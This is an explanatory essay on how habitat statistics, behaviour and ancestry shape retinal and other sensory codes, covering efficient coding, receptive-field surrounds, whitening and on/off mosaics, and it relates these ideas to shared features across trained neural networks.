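# How environments shape retinal and other sensory codes, and what this implies about features shared by neural networks

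## The retina, artificial networks and the argument that connects them

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into electrical signals, processes them and sends the result to the brain. Animals differ in which colours they can tell apart, which part of the scene they see most sharply, and which kinds of neuron carry the signal out of the eye. One explanation, which goes back to the early 1960s, traces many of these differences to the scenes each animal sees. If this is right, an eye that is mostly exposed to open grassland should encode images differently from one that is mostly exposed to murky water.

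A related question is why artificial neural networks that different teams build and train separately often develop similar internal detectors, for edges, curves or dogs' heads. These networks are the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, and engineers train them on examples instead of writing out rules. The similarities may arise because the networks learned from similar data or because their builders gave them similar designs. The evolution of eyes, repeated many times, seems to be a comparable experiment, which makes the eye an appealing place to look for an answer.

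### From light to the optic nerve

The retina detects light with two kinds of photoreceptor. Rods work in dim light, while cones need more light and provide colour vision and fine detail. Each photoreceptor contains an opsin, a light-absorbing protein that determines which wavelengths the cell responds to. One class of cone cannot distinguish colours alone, because it can respond identically to a weak light at a wavelength its opsin absorbs well and a strong light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly. Colour vision therefore depends on later neurons that subtract the output of one class of cone from that of another. The resulting signal is called a colour-opponent channel. According to *The vertebrate retina* (Baden, 2024), early vertebrates had four classes of cone, for red, green, blue and ultraviolet light.

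The photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, and the bipolar cells pass them to retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres (axons) run to the brain as the optic nerve. Horizontal cells carry signals sideways among the photoreceptors, and amacrine cells do the same among the bipolar and ganglion cells. These five classes of neuron sit in three layers of cell bodies, with two layers of connections between them, and Baden finds the same arrangement in every living vertebrate from lampreys to eagles. Signals travel almost entirely forwards from one layer to the next, and the brain never receives information that the ganglion cells discard. Ganglion cells are also the first stage to encode the image in spikes, the brief electrical pulses that travel down axons, and for that reason *Impact of Glaucomatous Ganglion Cell Damage on Central Visual Function* treats them as an upper limit on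 what the cortex can do with an image.

Each ganglion cell responds to only a small patch of the scene. Its receptive field is that patch, together with the pattern of light in it that changes the cell's response. Keffer Hartline mapped such patches in frogs in the 1930s, and Stephen Kuffler later found in cats that many of them have two concentric parts. A small spot of light on the centre made a cell fire strongly, and a larger spot that also covered the surrounding ring made it fire less. To a first approximation, the response is *c* − *ks*, where *c* is the average brightness in the centre, *s* the average brightness in the surround and *k* a weight somewhat below one. The cell therefore responds weakly to even light and strongly to local contrast. If *k* is 0.9, an even grey of brightness 100 gives a response of 10, while a spot of brightness 100 on a background of 20 gives 82. "On"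 cells fire more when the centre brightens, and "off" cells fire more when it darkens.

Ganglion cells fall into types, each a set of cells with the same shape, gene expression and response. The cells of each type usually cover the whole retina, so the brain receives many parallel versions of one scene. Baden counted about 40 types in mice, and *Synaptic Origins of the Complex Receptive Field Structure* puts the primate total at 20 or more. The two dominant systems in primates are midget cells, which carry spatial detail, and parasol cells, which carry temporal detail.

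Acuity, the fineness of detail that an eye can resolve, depends on how closely the ganglion cells sit and on how many photoreceptors feed each one. A human retina has 125 to 150 million photoreceptors but only about a million ganglion cells, according to *Microsaccades, Drifts, Hopf Bundle and Neurogeometry*. In the fovea, the small region at the centre of gaze, each ganglion cell receives signals from a single cone. Towards the edge of the retina, many rods feed one ganglion cell, which helps in dim light but makes the image coarser.

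Vertebrate retinas are more alike in their first stages of processing than in their last. Photoreceptors have changed so little over some 550 million years of vertebrate evolution that Baden matches the red cones of a lamprey with confidence to those of a human. The resemblance is weaker among bipolar cells, and weaker still among amacrine and ganglion cells. A few types of ganglion cell are conserved across distantly related species, including some that are themselves sensitive to light, but on the whole the ganglion cells, which send the retina's signals to the brain, vary most between species.

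### What neighbouring points in a scene have in common

Input statistics are the regularities in the signals a system receives. The best-studied regularity in vision is that neighbouring points tend to be alike. For example, a point on a tree trunk most likely has more trunk beside it. Simoncelli (2008), in *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*, compared pairs of pixels one, three and eight pixels apart in photographs of New York streets. When one pixel was bright, the other tended to be bright too, and the correlation weakened as the distance grew.

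The similarity between neighbouring points can also be described in terms of spatial frequency, the number of cycles from light to dark and back that fit into a given width of the scene. Low frequencies make up broad gradations, such as a sky that pales towards the horizon, and high frequencies make up fine texture. If neighbouring points are alike, most of the variation must be at low frequencies. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) measured this in six photographs of natural scenes from England and Greece. Amplitude fell roughly as 1/*f*, where *f* is spatial frequency. Power, the square of amplitude, therefore fell roughly as 1/*f*², so doubling the frequency cuts power to about a quarter.

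Field also gave a reason to expect an exponent of about two. Suppose that scenes have the same statistics from near and from far. Then every octave, meaning every doubling of frequency, should contain the same total energy. In a two-dimensional image the number of components at frequency *f* grows in proportion to *f*, and the energy in one octave is

$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{k}{u^2}\, 2\pi u \, du = 2\pi k \ln 2,$$

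which does not depend on *f*. A steeper or shallower fall would favour one end of the range.

This is a rough average, and Field named the night sky and a field of grass as exceptions. Such exceptions matter because if every habitat had identical statistics, the statistics could not explain why animals from different habitats have different eyes. When Simoncelli generated random images with the right power spectrum and no other structure, they looked like clouds. The spectrum does not capture edges, objects and their usual arrangement, and an eye or a network may depend on those regularities as well.

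Photoreceptors also add random fluctuation, or noise, to the image. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Natural scenes have little power at high frequencies, so noise obscures fine detail first when the light fades.

### Features in artificial networks

An artificial network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by adjustable numbers (weights), adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) specify such a system by four ingredients. The architecture is the fixed layout of layer types, sizes and connections. The data are the examples used for training. The task, or training objective, is the quantity that training improves, such as how accurately the network labels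 photographs. The learning rule starts from random weights and changes them step by step to improve the objective.

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in the network's activity, represents. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the units in one layer. The clearest examples of features are in the first layer of networks trained on photographs, where most units are edge detectors or colour-contrast detectors. Edge detectors respond to a small patch of light and dark stripes at one orientation. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour meets a roughly complementary one, such as blue against yellow. The colour-contrast detectors resemble the retina's opponent channels. The edge detectors most closely resemble cells further along the visual pathway, in the cortex, since a typical retinal ganglion cell has a round centre and surround and therefore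 no preferred orientation.

These first-layer detectors appear so reliably that researchers had come to expect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that deeper layers also share features across networks. The last of three claims they labelled speculative reads, "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The claim is now known as universality. As evidence, they cited curve detectors and units that respond to coarse texture on one side and fine texture on the other. Both kinds appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, which differ in design. Some low-level features also recurred in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled objects.

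Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They also objected to earlier work of the same kind because a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body can respond to nearly the same pictures and still be different features. All of these networks had learned from photographs and were convolutional, which means that they applied the same small detectors at each position in the image. Either the shared data or the shared design could therefore explain why curve detectors recur.

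Later comparisons cover far more models, with mixed results. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divided the representations of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, where values near 1 mean consistent recurrence. Neither architecture, objective nor training data alone explained the pattern. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that, in pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features are enough to reach 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. In language models, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* found that models within one family use a consistent circuit to compare numbers, while other families use quite different mechanisms.

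### One formula for eyes and networks

Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, gives a general formula for the best sensory code, and its parts have rough counterparts in a network. Let θ stand for whatever is adjustable about a neuron, such as the shape of its receptive field. Let *s* be the stimulus and *r* the response. The best setting is then

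$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \big\langle U_{\text{obj}}(\theta; r, s) - \lambda\, C(\theta; r, s) \big\rangle_{p(r,s)}$$

The optimal θ makes the objective minus the cost as large as possible on average. *U*<sub>obj</sub> measures how well the neuron does its job, *C* measures the cost, such as the energy used, and λ sets how heavily that cost counts. The angle brackets stand for an average over pairs of stimuli and responses, weighted by how often each pair occurs, so the distribution *p*(*r*, *s*) depends on both the scenes and the noise.

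In an invented example of this trade-off, one receptive field conveys 10 bits of information and uses 4 units of energy, while another conveys 8 bits and uses 1. With λ = 0.5, the first scores higher, at 8 against 7.5. With λ = 1, the second scores higher, at 7 against 6, even though the scenes are the same.

A researcher who uses the formula has to choose the objective, and Młynarski describes two traditions for doing so. In the first, which follows work on the frog by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, the objective is a task directly useful to the animal, such as detecting insects. In the second, which follows Horace Barlow, the objective is the amount of information conveyed. With Barlow's objective, the formula expresses efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons convey as much information as they can with limited resources. In both traditions, the researcher computes θ* and compares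 it with the real neuron. A close match counts as evidence that evolution and development have pushed the neuron towards that objective.

Several parts of the formula can make neurons differ. A difference in objective, scenes or noise is enough to give two cells different best settings. Cells can also differ when their objective and input match, if selection acts on the whole population, because a second identical cell would mostly repeat the first. Limits on energy and wiring are another source of variety. A difference between two retinas therefore cannot be traced to one part of the formula without other evidence.

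| Part of the formula | In the retina | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of stimuli and noise | The scenes an animal sees, and noise in its neurons | Training data |
| Objective | Information conveyed, or success at some task | Training objective |
| Limits | Energy, space for axons, inherited cell classes and wiring | Architecture |
| Search for the best setting | Evolution and development | Learning rule |

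The correspondence is loose in places. An architecture is more a boundary than a penalty, because it determines which settings are possible. Data and objective also overlap. Simon and colleagues define a dataset as pairs of an input and a target output, so two networks that learn from the same labelled photographs share both the images and the task. Finally, engineers can vary the entries in the right-hand column one at a time, whereas biologists have to infer an animal's entries from its finished eye.

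### The argument

The argument from eyes to networks has four steps:

1. Vertebrate retinas share a basic plan.
2. Their features nevertheless differ where their inputs differ.
3. So inputs, and not the shared plan, shape the features.
4. So when separately trained networks share features, the cause is their shared training data and not a shared architecture.

Step 1 is ordinary anatomy. Step 2 is a claim about many species. *Understanding the retinal basis of vision across species* (Baden, Euler and Berens, 2019) calls every species' retina unique, but the argument also requires the differences between retinas to correspond to differences in input. Step 3 infers a cause from this correlation. Step 4 extends the claim from animals to machines and relies on the correspondence in the table. Its conclusion is related to the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks become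 more alike as they grow.

Step 3 is not the only explanation for why two retinas differ, since the cause could be input, behaviour or inherited structure. The argument favours input, meaning that the statistics of the scenes and the noise determine the code. But behaviour could also matter, because an animal that hunts insects and one that watches for hawks can live in the same meadow and use different information from it. Inherited structure could matter too, because every species starts from the eye its ancestors had. In a network, these three explanations correspond to the data, the objective and the architecture.

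The three seldom vary separately in nature, and Baden's account of the dolphin's history involves all of them. Early mammals, which were mostly nocturnal, went from four classes of cone to two. Some of their descendants returned to the sea and grew very large. A large whale needs to see things at least several metres away, and water filters out nearly all colour over such distances. Many whales also dived to depths that little light reaches. The lineage lost another class of cone, and colour vision with it. Dolphins later became smaller and moved back towards the surface, where colour might again be useful, but they have not regained the lost cone class. Many fish still have all four classes, including some whose visual surroundings overlap with the dolphin's.

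## The view that input statistics set the code

Input, behaviour and ancestry could each explain why two retinas differ, but input has the most developed theory. Researchers can photograph a habitat, calculate the best code for the photographs and compare it with a real neuron. If the two agree, and the calculation did not use recordings from the neuron, the habitat's scenes are a strong candidate for what shaped the neuron's code.

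### Barlow's proposal

By 1961 physiologists had recorded from many sensory nerves without agreeing on what the neurons were for. Horace Barlow compared this to studying a wing without knowing that birds fly. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) considered three purposes for a sensory relay, a stage such as the retina where one set of neurons passes signals to another. A relay might detect "passwords", stimuli that trigger a particular response, such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap. It might be an adjustable filter that other parts of the nervous system control. Or it might recode messages to make them less redundant while losing little information. Barlow did not think these ideas excluded one another, but most of his paper is about redundancy, and efficient coding developed from that part.

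Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity not needed to carry its messages. A message with probability *P* carries −log₂ *P* bits of information, so a rare message carries more than a common one. If messages carry *H* bits on average and the channel uses *C* bits for each, the redundancy is 1 − *H*/*C*. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, give the example of an alphabet of four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12, which carry 1.73 bits on average. A code with two binary digits for every letter has a redundancy of about 13.5 per cent. If the most common letter gets one digit, the next gets two and the other two get three each, the average length falls to 1.75 digits and the redundancy to about 1 per cent. Which code is shorter depends on the probabilities. If all four letters were equally common, the second code would average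 2.25 digits per letter, more than the two-digit code.

To apply this to nerves, Barlow made assumptions that he admitted were too simple. He assumed that there is no noise, and that in each short interval a fibre either carries an impulse or does not. He also assumed that the number of fibres is fixed but their average firing rate can change. Under these assumptions, the least redundant code uses the fewest impulses for the most common inputs.

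Barlow illustrated this with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. There are four possible input patterns and 24 ways to assign output patterns to them without losing information. The most common input should produce no impulses and the rarest should produce impulses in both output fibres, which leaves only two codes. Suppose the most common input is silence and the rarest is B firing without A. In both remaining codes, one output fibre then fires exactly when A and B differ. Input frequencies alone can therefore lead to a neuron that signals a difference, as a ganglion cell with a centre and surround does. Barlow also predicted that a relay's code should change with the probabilities of the stimuli it relays. If he was right, animals that see different things should have different codes.

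Natural selection could favour efficient codes because, as Price and Gavornik point out, spikes use a lot of energy and higher firing rates need thicker axons. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, cites estimates that photoreceptors collect more than five million bits per second, while human perception takes in 40 to 50. Television engineers in the 1950s estimated that ordinary pictures could be well over 90 per cent redundant, which would leave plenty of room for compression.

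Atick separates two sources of redundancy, the unequal use of symbols and the dependence between them. Written English has 27 symbols, counting the space. Each would carry about 4.75 bits if all were equally common and independent. Unequal frequencies reduce this to 4.03 bits, and the dependence of each letter on its neighbours reduces it to about 1.4. For a neuron, unequal use means that it rarely uses part of its response range. Dependence is the larger problem for a whole retina, since adjacent photoreceptors receive similar light.

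### The response curve of a fly neuron

The best-known test of efficient coding in a single neuron concerns how unequally the neuron uses its response levels. Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron’s information capacity*, studied the large monopolar cells of the blowfly, which respond to contrast. The contrast at a point is *c* = (*I* − *I*₀)/*I*₀, where *I* is the brightness of the point and *I*₀ is the average brightness around it, so a perfectly black point has a contrast of −1.

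Like any neuron, the cell has a limited number of response levels that later neurons can tell apart. If it is too sensitive, all high contrasts produce the same maximum response. If it is not sensitive enough, low contrasts produce no distinguishable response. The cell conveys the most information when it uses every level equally often, and only one rising curve achieves this:

$$g(c) = g_{\max}\int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\, dc'$$

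Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of each contrast in the habitat and *g*<sub>max</sub> is the largest response. The integral is the cumulative distribution, the share of contrasts lower than *c*. A contrast that exceeds 80 per cent of those in the habitat should therefore produce 80 per cent of the maximum response. The response curve is steepest where contrasts are most common.

Laughlin measured contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation and plotted their cumulative distribution. He then recorded how the fly's cells responded to sudden increases and decreases in light. In Atick's account of the experiment, the responses lie very close to the cumulative curve. Because Laughlin derived that curve from the vegetation and not from the fly, the match is strong evidence that the scenes determine the shape of the cells' response curve.

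The same neuron would need a different curve in another environment. For an invented example, suppose the neuron has 100 response levels, and contrasts vary widely in a sunlit wood but are mostly close to zero on a foggy shore. All values within each contrast range in the table are equally likely.

| Range of contrast | Share in the wood | Best response at top of range | Share on the shore | Best response at top of range |
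|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.6 | 15% | 15 | 2% | 2 |
| −0.6 to −0.2 | 20% | 35 | 13% | 15 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 30% | 65 | 70% | 85 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 20% | 85 | 13% | 98 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 15% | 100 | 2% | 100 |

The best curve gives contrasts between −0.2 and 0.2 30 levels in the wood and 70 on the shore. With the best curve for its habitat, the neuron conveys log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. If a neuron with the shore curve moved to the wood, the darkest 15 per cent of contrasts would share two levels, and the brightest 15 per cent would share another two. The neuron would convey about 5.89 bits, the same as one with 59 equally used levels. The neuron, its energy supply and its objective are the same in both habitats, so the difference between the curves comes entirely from the scenes.

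Laughlin did not make this comparison, since he matched one kind of cell to one collection of scenes. The derivation also assumes that the cell's objective is to maximize information and that all response levels are equally easy to tell apart. If high responses were noisier than low ones, the best curve would produce them less often. The derivation also leaves out noise in the input, which is reasonable for a fly in bright light but not for an animal at dusk.

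### Why receptive fields have surrounds

Nearby points in an image tend to have related brightness. In 1982, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed that the surround of a retinal receptive field uses this dependence to predict the brightness at a point from the brightness around it. If the prediction is good, the cell can subtract it and send only the error. Młynarski describes this as a way to reduce the range of signals the cell has to carry.

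Suppose that brightness, measured from its average, has a variance of 1 at every point and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. The best linear guess from one neighbour is 0.9 times the neighbour's brightness. Subtracting this guess leaves a signal with a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The weight of 0.9 corresponds to *k* in the formula *c* − *ks* for a ganglion cell's response. If neighbouring points were uncorrelated, the best weight would be zero and the cell would have no surround.

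Noise makes a single neighbour less useful. If each photoreceptor adds noise with a variance of 1, the best weight on one neighbour halves to 0.45, and the guess accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variance in the true brightness at the centre. Using six neighbours, each correlated at 0.9 with the centre and with one another, would raise this to about 75 per cent, because their noise partly averages out. Without noise, going from one neighbour to six would raise it only from 81 to 88 per cent. The best surround in dim light is therefore wide and shallow. Smoother scenes also favour a wider surround, because more distant points still help to predict the centre.

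### Whitening and its limit

Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich derived a similar receptive field by analyzing spatial frequencies. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (Atick and Redlich, 1992), they argued that the retina makes its output signals as independent as noise allows. Natural scenes have most of their power at low frequencies. A filter that equalizes power across frequencies, known as a whitening filter, removes the correlations between points.

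Let *S*(*f*) be the power of the scene at spatial frequency *f*, and let *K*(*f*) be the factor by which the retina multiplies the amplitude there. In Atick's derivation, the best linear filter without noise minimises

$$E = \int \big[K(f)^2 S(f) - \mu \log K(f)^2\big]\, df.$$

The first term is the total power of the output. The second represents the information the filter keeps, weighted by μ. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *K*² is zero at every frequency, so *S* − μ/*K*² = 0 and *K* = √(μ/*S*). The output power *K*²*S* is then the same at every frequency. For natural scenes, *S* is roughly 1/*f*², so the filter grows in proportion to *f*, weakening broad gradations and strengthening fine detail.

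Atick compared this with two older sets of measurements, made in bright light, of how contrast sensitivity varies with spatial frequency. He multiplied each measured curve by 1/*f*, the amplitude of natural scenes, to estimate the amplitude of the retina's output. The output was flat at low frequencies, as whitening requires, but fell above the frequency where sensitivity peaked.

Whitening has to stop somewhere because photoreceptor noise has roughly equal power at all frequencies. A filter that kept growing with *f* would amplify the noise most where the scene contributes least. Atick therefore added a stage that smooths the image before whitening it. In a simple version of this scheme, the smoothing factor is *S*/(*S* + *N*), where *N* is the noise power. This is the linear filter that recovers the scene with the smallest average squared error. Whitening then multiplies the result by 1/√*S*.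 With *S* = 1/*f*², the two stages together give

$$K(f) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{S}} \cdot \frac{S}{S+N} = \frac{f}{1 + N f^2}.$$

At low frequencies *K* is close to *f*, so the filter whitens. At high frequencies it is close to 1/(*Nf*), so the filter smooths. The filter changes from whitening to smoothing at the frequency where signal and noise have equal power, *f* = 1/√*N*. If *N* rises from 0.01 to 0.25, this frequency falls from 10 to 2.

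| Spatial frequency | Filter when *N* = 0.01 | Filter when *N* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

The centre of the receptive field is roughly as wide as half a cycle at the peak frequency. If frequency is in cycles per degree, the centre grows from about 0.05 to about 0.25 degrees as the light dims. The surround also grows fivefold, because changing *N* rescales this filter without changing its shape. In dim light, the eye therefore resolves less detail but produces a more reliable image. If the light fades so far that the peak falls below the lowest frequency in view, only the smoothing part of the filter remains and the surround has no visible effect.

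Light level matters in the calculation because it changes the signal-to-noise ratio. Photons arrive at random, so noise power grows in proportion to the light, while signal power grows as its square. A tenth of the light therefore gives a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio. Atick and Redlich predicted that contrast sensitivity should stay about the same as the light changes at low spatial frequencies, and grow as the square root of the light at high ones. Atick set a few constants once, changed only the light level and obtained a family of curves close to those Van Nes and Bouman measured in people in 1967. A match to the whole family is much less likely to be luck than a match to one curve at one light level.

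The agreement is weaker for single cells. Atick notes that the preferred frequency of recorded ganglion cells changes less with light level than a human observer's does. He attributes the discrepancy to the assumption that every cell has the same filter, when filters vary in a real retina.

Whitening alone does not produce a round receptive field, because white signals can be mixed in ways that leave them white. Atick obtained compact, round fields by requiring every cell to apply the same filter at its own position and to draw on nearby photoreceptors. Młynarski describes models that learn either centre-surround fields or the striped edge detectors of the visual cortex from natural images, depending on how the modeller limits the connections. In Atick's model, the scenes determine how the filter rises at low frequencies, noise and the eye's optics determine how it falls at high ones, and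 the limits on wiring help determine its shape in space.

The most efficient code also depends on where noise enters, so the same scenes and the same objective can favour boosting either the weak signals or the strong ones. Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, explain that whitening is best when most of the noise enters after the filter, because amplifying a weak signal then lifts it above the noise. If most of the noise is already in the input, amplification raises the signal and the noise together, and it is better to favour the strong signals. In experiments they describe, people looking for patches of artificial texture most easily detected the patterns that vary most in natural scenes, as efficient coding theory predicts when input noise dominates.

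### Populations of cells

A filter for one cell cannot explain how many cells of each type a retina contains. Many retinas have more off cells than on cells, and in 2010 Ratliff and colleagues linked this to an excess of dark contrasts in natural scenes. Suppose four points in a scene have a brightness of 10 and a fifth has a brightness of 60. The average is 20, so four points are darker than average and only one is brighter. If brightness is usually distributed this way, off cells have more to signal, and a retina with a limited number of cells should have more off cells than on cells.

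In this explanation, the scenes determine the direction of the imbalance, but the number of cells and the energy each one uses are assumptions. Energy use may also explain why there are separate on and off cells at all. Młynarski cites a theoretical study by Gjorgjieva, Sompolinsky and Meister (2014) in which an on cell and an off cell together conveyed as much information as two cells of the same type but used less energy.

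Other models address why there are more than two types. They optimise all the cells together, which favours cells that respond to something their neighbours don't. According to Młynarski, enlarging a model population that encodes natural videos produces new types with different receptive fields in space and time. In 2018 Ocko and colleagues obtained a similar result with pink noise, random patterns whose power falls with frequency much as it does in natural scenes. Since pink noise contains no objects or edges, simple correlations must be enough to produce several types in such a model. But the number of types also depends on the number of cells. Two animals in the same habitat could therefore have different sets of types because one has a bigger eye or a thicker optic nerve.

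These models still fall far short of the 20 to 40 ganglion cell types in real retinas. Tesileanu and colleagues list explaining the full range among the open problems for efficient coding. They expect a solution to require accounting for how natural scenes change over time and how visual features relate to important behaviours.

The arrangement of cells gives a more detailed test. The receptive fields of cells of one type form a mosaic, a regular grid that covers the visual field with little overlap. Jun, Field and Pearson (2021), in *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*, asked how the mosaics of on and off cells should be positioned relative to each other. They built a model with 100 cells, each a linear filter followed by a threshold, and trained it on patches of natural photographs 18 pixels square. They added noise to both the pixels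 and the firing rates, and fixed every cell's average firing rate at the same value to represent the energy that spikes use. Training started from random filters and adjusted the filters, gains and thresholds to maximise the information that the firing rates carried about the patches.

The trained cells had centres and surrounds. They fell into an on group and an off group, each of which formed a nearly hexagonal mosaic. When noise in the firing rates was low, the on and off cells sat at almost the same points. When the noise was high, the off cells sat in the gaps between the on cells, an arrangement Jun and colleagues call antialignment.

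They traced the switch to the cells' thresholds. With little noise, the best thresholds are low, so an on cell and an off cell at slightly different points often fire together and carry partly the same information. This doesn't happen if both cells share the same point, because one point cannot be both brighter and darker than its surroundings. With more noise, the best thresholds are higher and each cell fires only for strong stimuli. Neighbouring on and off cells then seldom fire together wherever they are, and spreading them out covers more positions.

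Scenes also affect the thresholds, because extremely bright, extremely dark or very high-contrast patches raise the optimal values. When Jun and colleagues removed these patches from the training set, it took more noise to produce antialignment, and when they added more of them, it took less. The model cells and training method stayed the same, so this shows that scenes alone can change how a model population is arranged.

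The model is weaker as evidence about real eyes. The same laboratory had already found that real on and off mosaics are antialigned when the cells encode similar features, so the model explained a known result. It could also have explained aligned mosaics, because it produces either arrangement depending on the noise. Jun and colleagues infer that the retina suits dim or low-contrast conditions, where every bit of signal matters. The benefit of the arrangement is modest, at about 4 per cent more information, compared with about 20 per cent for having a surround.

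Jun and colleagues also found that centres and surrounds did not emerge from artificial images that had the pairwise correlations of natural scenes but no other structure. Atick had derived centres and surrounds from those correlations alone. The results probably differ because Atick gave every cell the same filter, while Jun and colleagues let each filter develop separately. When they imposed a centre and surround on the filters, mosaics appeared even with the artificial images. The statistics that matter to a code therefore depend partly on how much structure the system starts with.

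### What would count against the theory

Efficient coding makes claims that observations could contradict. In the limiting case, which *Natural scenes* mentions, a visual system that had adapted to random, uncorrelated stimuli should be different from ours. By the whitening argument it should have no surrounds, because there would be nothing to predict. In ordinary habitats, several findings would be evidence against the theory:

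- The response curve of a neuron is steepest at contrasts that the animal rarely meets, even though all its response levels are equally reliable.
- Surrounds become narrower and stronger as the light fades. In mice the difference across the retina runs the other way, as the theory predicts, with weaker surrounds where the scene is dimmer.
- Ganglion cells remain strongly correlated at frequencies where the signal is far above the noise and most of the noise enters after the filter. Some recordings do show more correlation than whitening allows.
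- On cells outnumber off cells in a habitat where dark contrasts are more common than bright ones.

If input statistics set the code, two retinas should have different codes when their scenes differ substantially but their noise, resource demands and numbers of cells are the same. It is hard to establish that those other conditions are the same. A researcher who has not measured the noise, the energy used by a spike or the length of a connection can choose values that make the theory fit. Barlow called his proposals "orientating ideas", to be judged by whether they made sense of known facts and led to fruitful experiments. That standard is reasonable for a new idea but too lenient for a claim about what causes species to differ. Laughlin's work on the fly and the curves at different light levels are the best evidence because the researchers had the least freedom to adjust the predictions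 to fit.

Barlow also left open how quickly a code should adapt to a change in input. Tesileanu and colleagues suggest that evolution fits the fixed layout of a sensory system to typical surroundings, while plasticity makes finer adjustments during an animal's life. If an eye can adapt within minutes, two species from different habitats may not need different inherited retinas. Failing to find a difference between them would then be weak evidence against efficient coding, and a difference in the recordings might reflect recent experience rather than ancestry.

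All of these derivations treat every bit of information as equally valuable. Price and Gavornik report the common objection that some information matters far more than the rest to a particular animal. Atick partly agreed, writing that an animal with very specific needs could have detectors for particular objects early in its visual pathway and discard almost everything else. But he thought efficient recoding was the better strategy for higher animals, whose needs are broader and whose surroundings change.

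## The views that behaviour or inherited construction sets the code

The frog seems to be the kind of animal with very specific needs that Atick had in mind. It hunts by sight but snaps only at food that moves, so it will starve among motionless insects. It will also leap at almost any moving object of the right size, including a dangled piece of meat. A retina that picks out small moving things may be more useful to a frog than one that conveys as many bits as possible.

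### The frog's detectors

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Earlier experimenters had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues thought the results could be true and still misleading, because a spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and any of these might excite the cell. They planned to show the frog things it would eat, things it would flee from and plain geometrical shapes. They placed the frog's eye at the centre of a grey aluminium hemisphere and moved objects across its view with a magnet behind the metal.

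"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" describes four kinds of optic nerve fibre, each spread evenly over the whole retina. The first fires for as long as a sharp edge stays in its receptive field. The second, called a "net convexity" detector, responds to small dark objects with curved edges and became famous as a fly detector. The third responds to moving edges and the fourth to dimming. The responses were nearly independent of the overall light level, which would help a frog recognise a fly at noon and at dusk. One edge-detecting fibre still responded to a dark disc after the light had fallen almost a thousandfold.

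The experiment showed what excites the fibres, but not why frogs have them. Lettvin and colleagues chose their stimuli with the frog's habits in mind, which made a match with those habits easier to find. They also didn't measure the statistics of pond scenes, so they couldn't check whether an efficient code for them would include similar cells. They limited their interpretation to the frog.

### Why a common stimulus may matter little

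Efficient coding averages over everything an animal sees, so rare events count for little even if the animal's life depends on them. For an invented example, suppose a mouse has room for one more kind of ganglion cell. One candidate reports whether the ground ahead is light or dark, and each is true half the time. The other reports whether a hawk is overhead, which is true at one moment in a thousand. If both cells are perfectly accurate, the ground cell conveys 1 bit per moment, while the hawk cell conveys

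$$-0.001\log_2 0.001 - 0.999\log_2 0.999 \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}.$$

A hawk's appearance carries almost 10 bits, but hawks appear so seldom that this adds little to the average. By this measure the ground cell is almost 90 times as good.

The order reverses if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the mouse loses 1 unit when it misjudges the ground and 5,000 when it misses a hawk. Without the ground cell, it guesses wrongly half the time and loses 0.5 units per moment on average. Without the hawk cell, it never flees and loses an average of 5. The hawk cell is now ten times as valuable as the ground cell, although the scenes are the same.

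Real mice seem to have many cells that serve as such an alarm. *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) notes that the most common type of ganglion cell in the mouse, at 13 per cent of the total, probably detects predators overhead.

### Hunting zebrafish and the mouse's horizon

Research on zebrafish has linked ultraviolet cones to hunting. The larvae hunt paramecia, single-celled animals that scatter ultraviolet light and so, according to *From perception to behavior*, look like bright dots on a dark background. The cones are concentrated in a patch of retina called the strike zone, which receives light from ahead and slightly above.

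In *Fovea-like Photoreceptor Specializations Underlie Single UV Cone Driven Prey-Capture Behavior in Zebrafish*, Yoshimatsu, Schröder and colleagues (2020) found that the cones in this patch are specialised as well as numerous. The patch is more than ten times as likely to detect an ultraviolet photon as other parts of the retina. Its cones also keep calcium raised at their synapses, which helps them signal bright objects. Yoshimatsu and colleagues suggest that a larva may hunt using the signal from one cone at a time.

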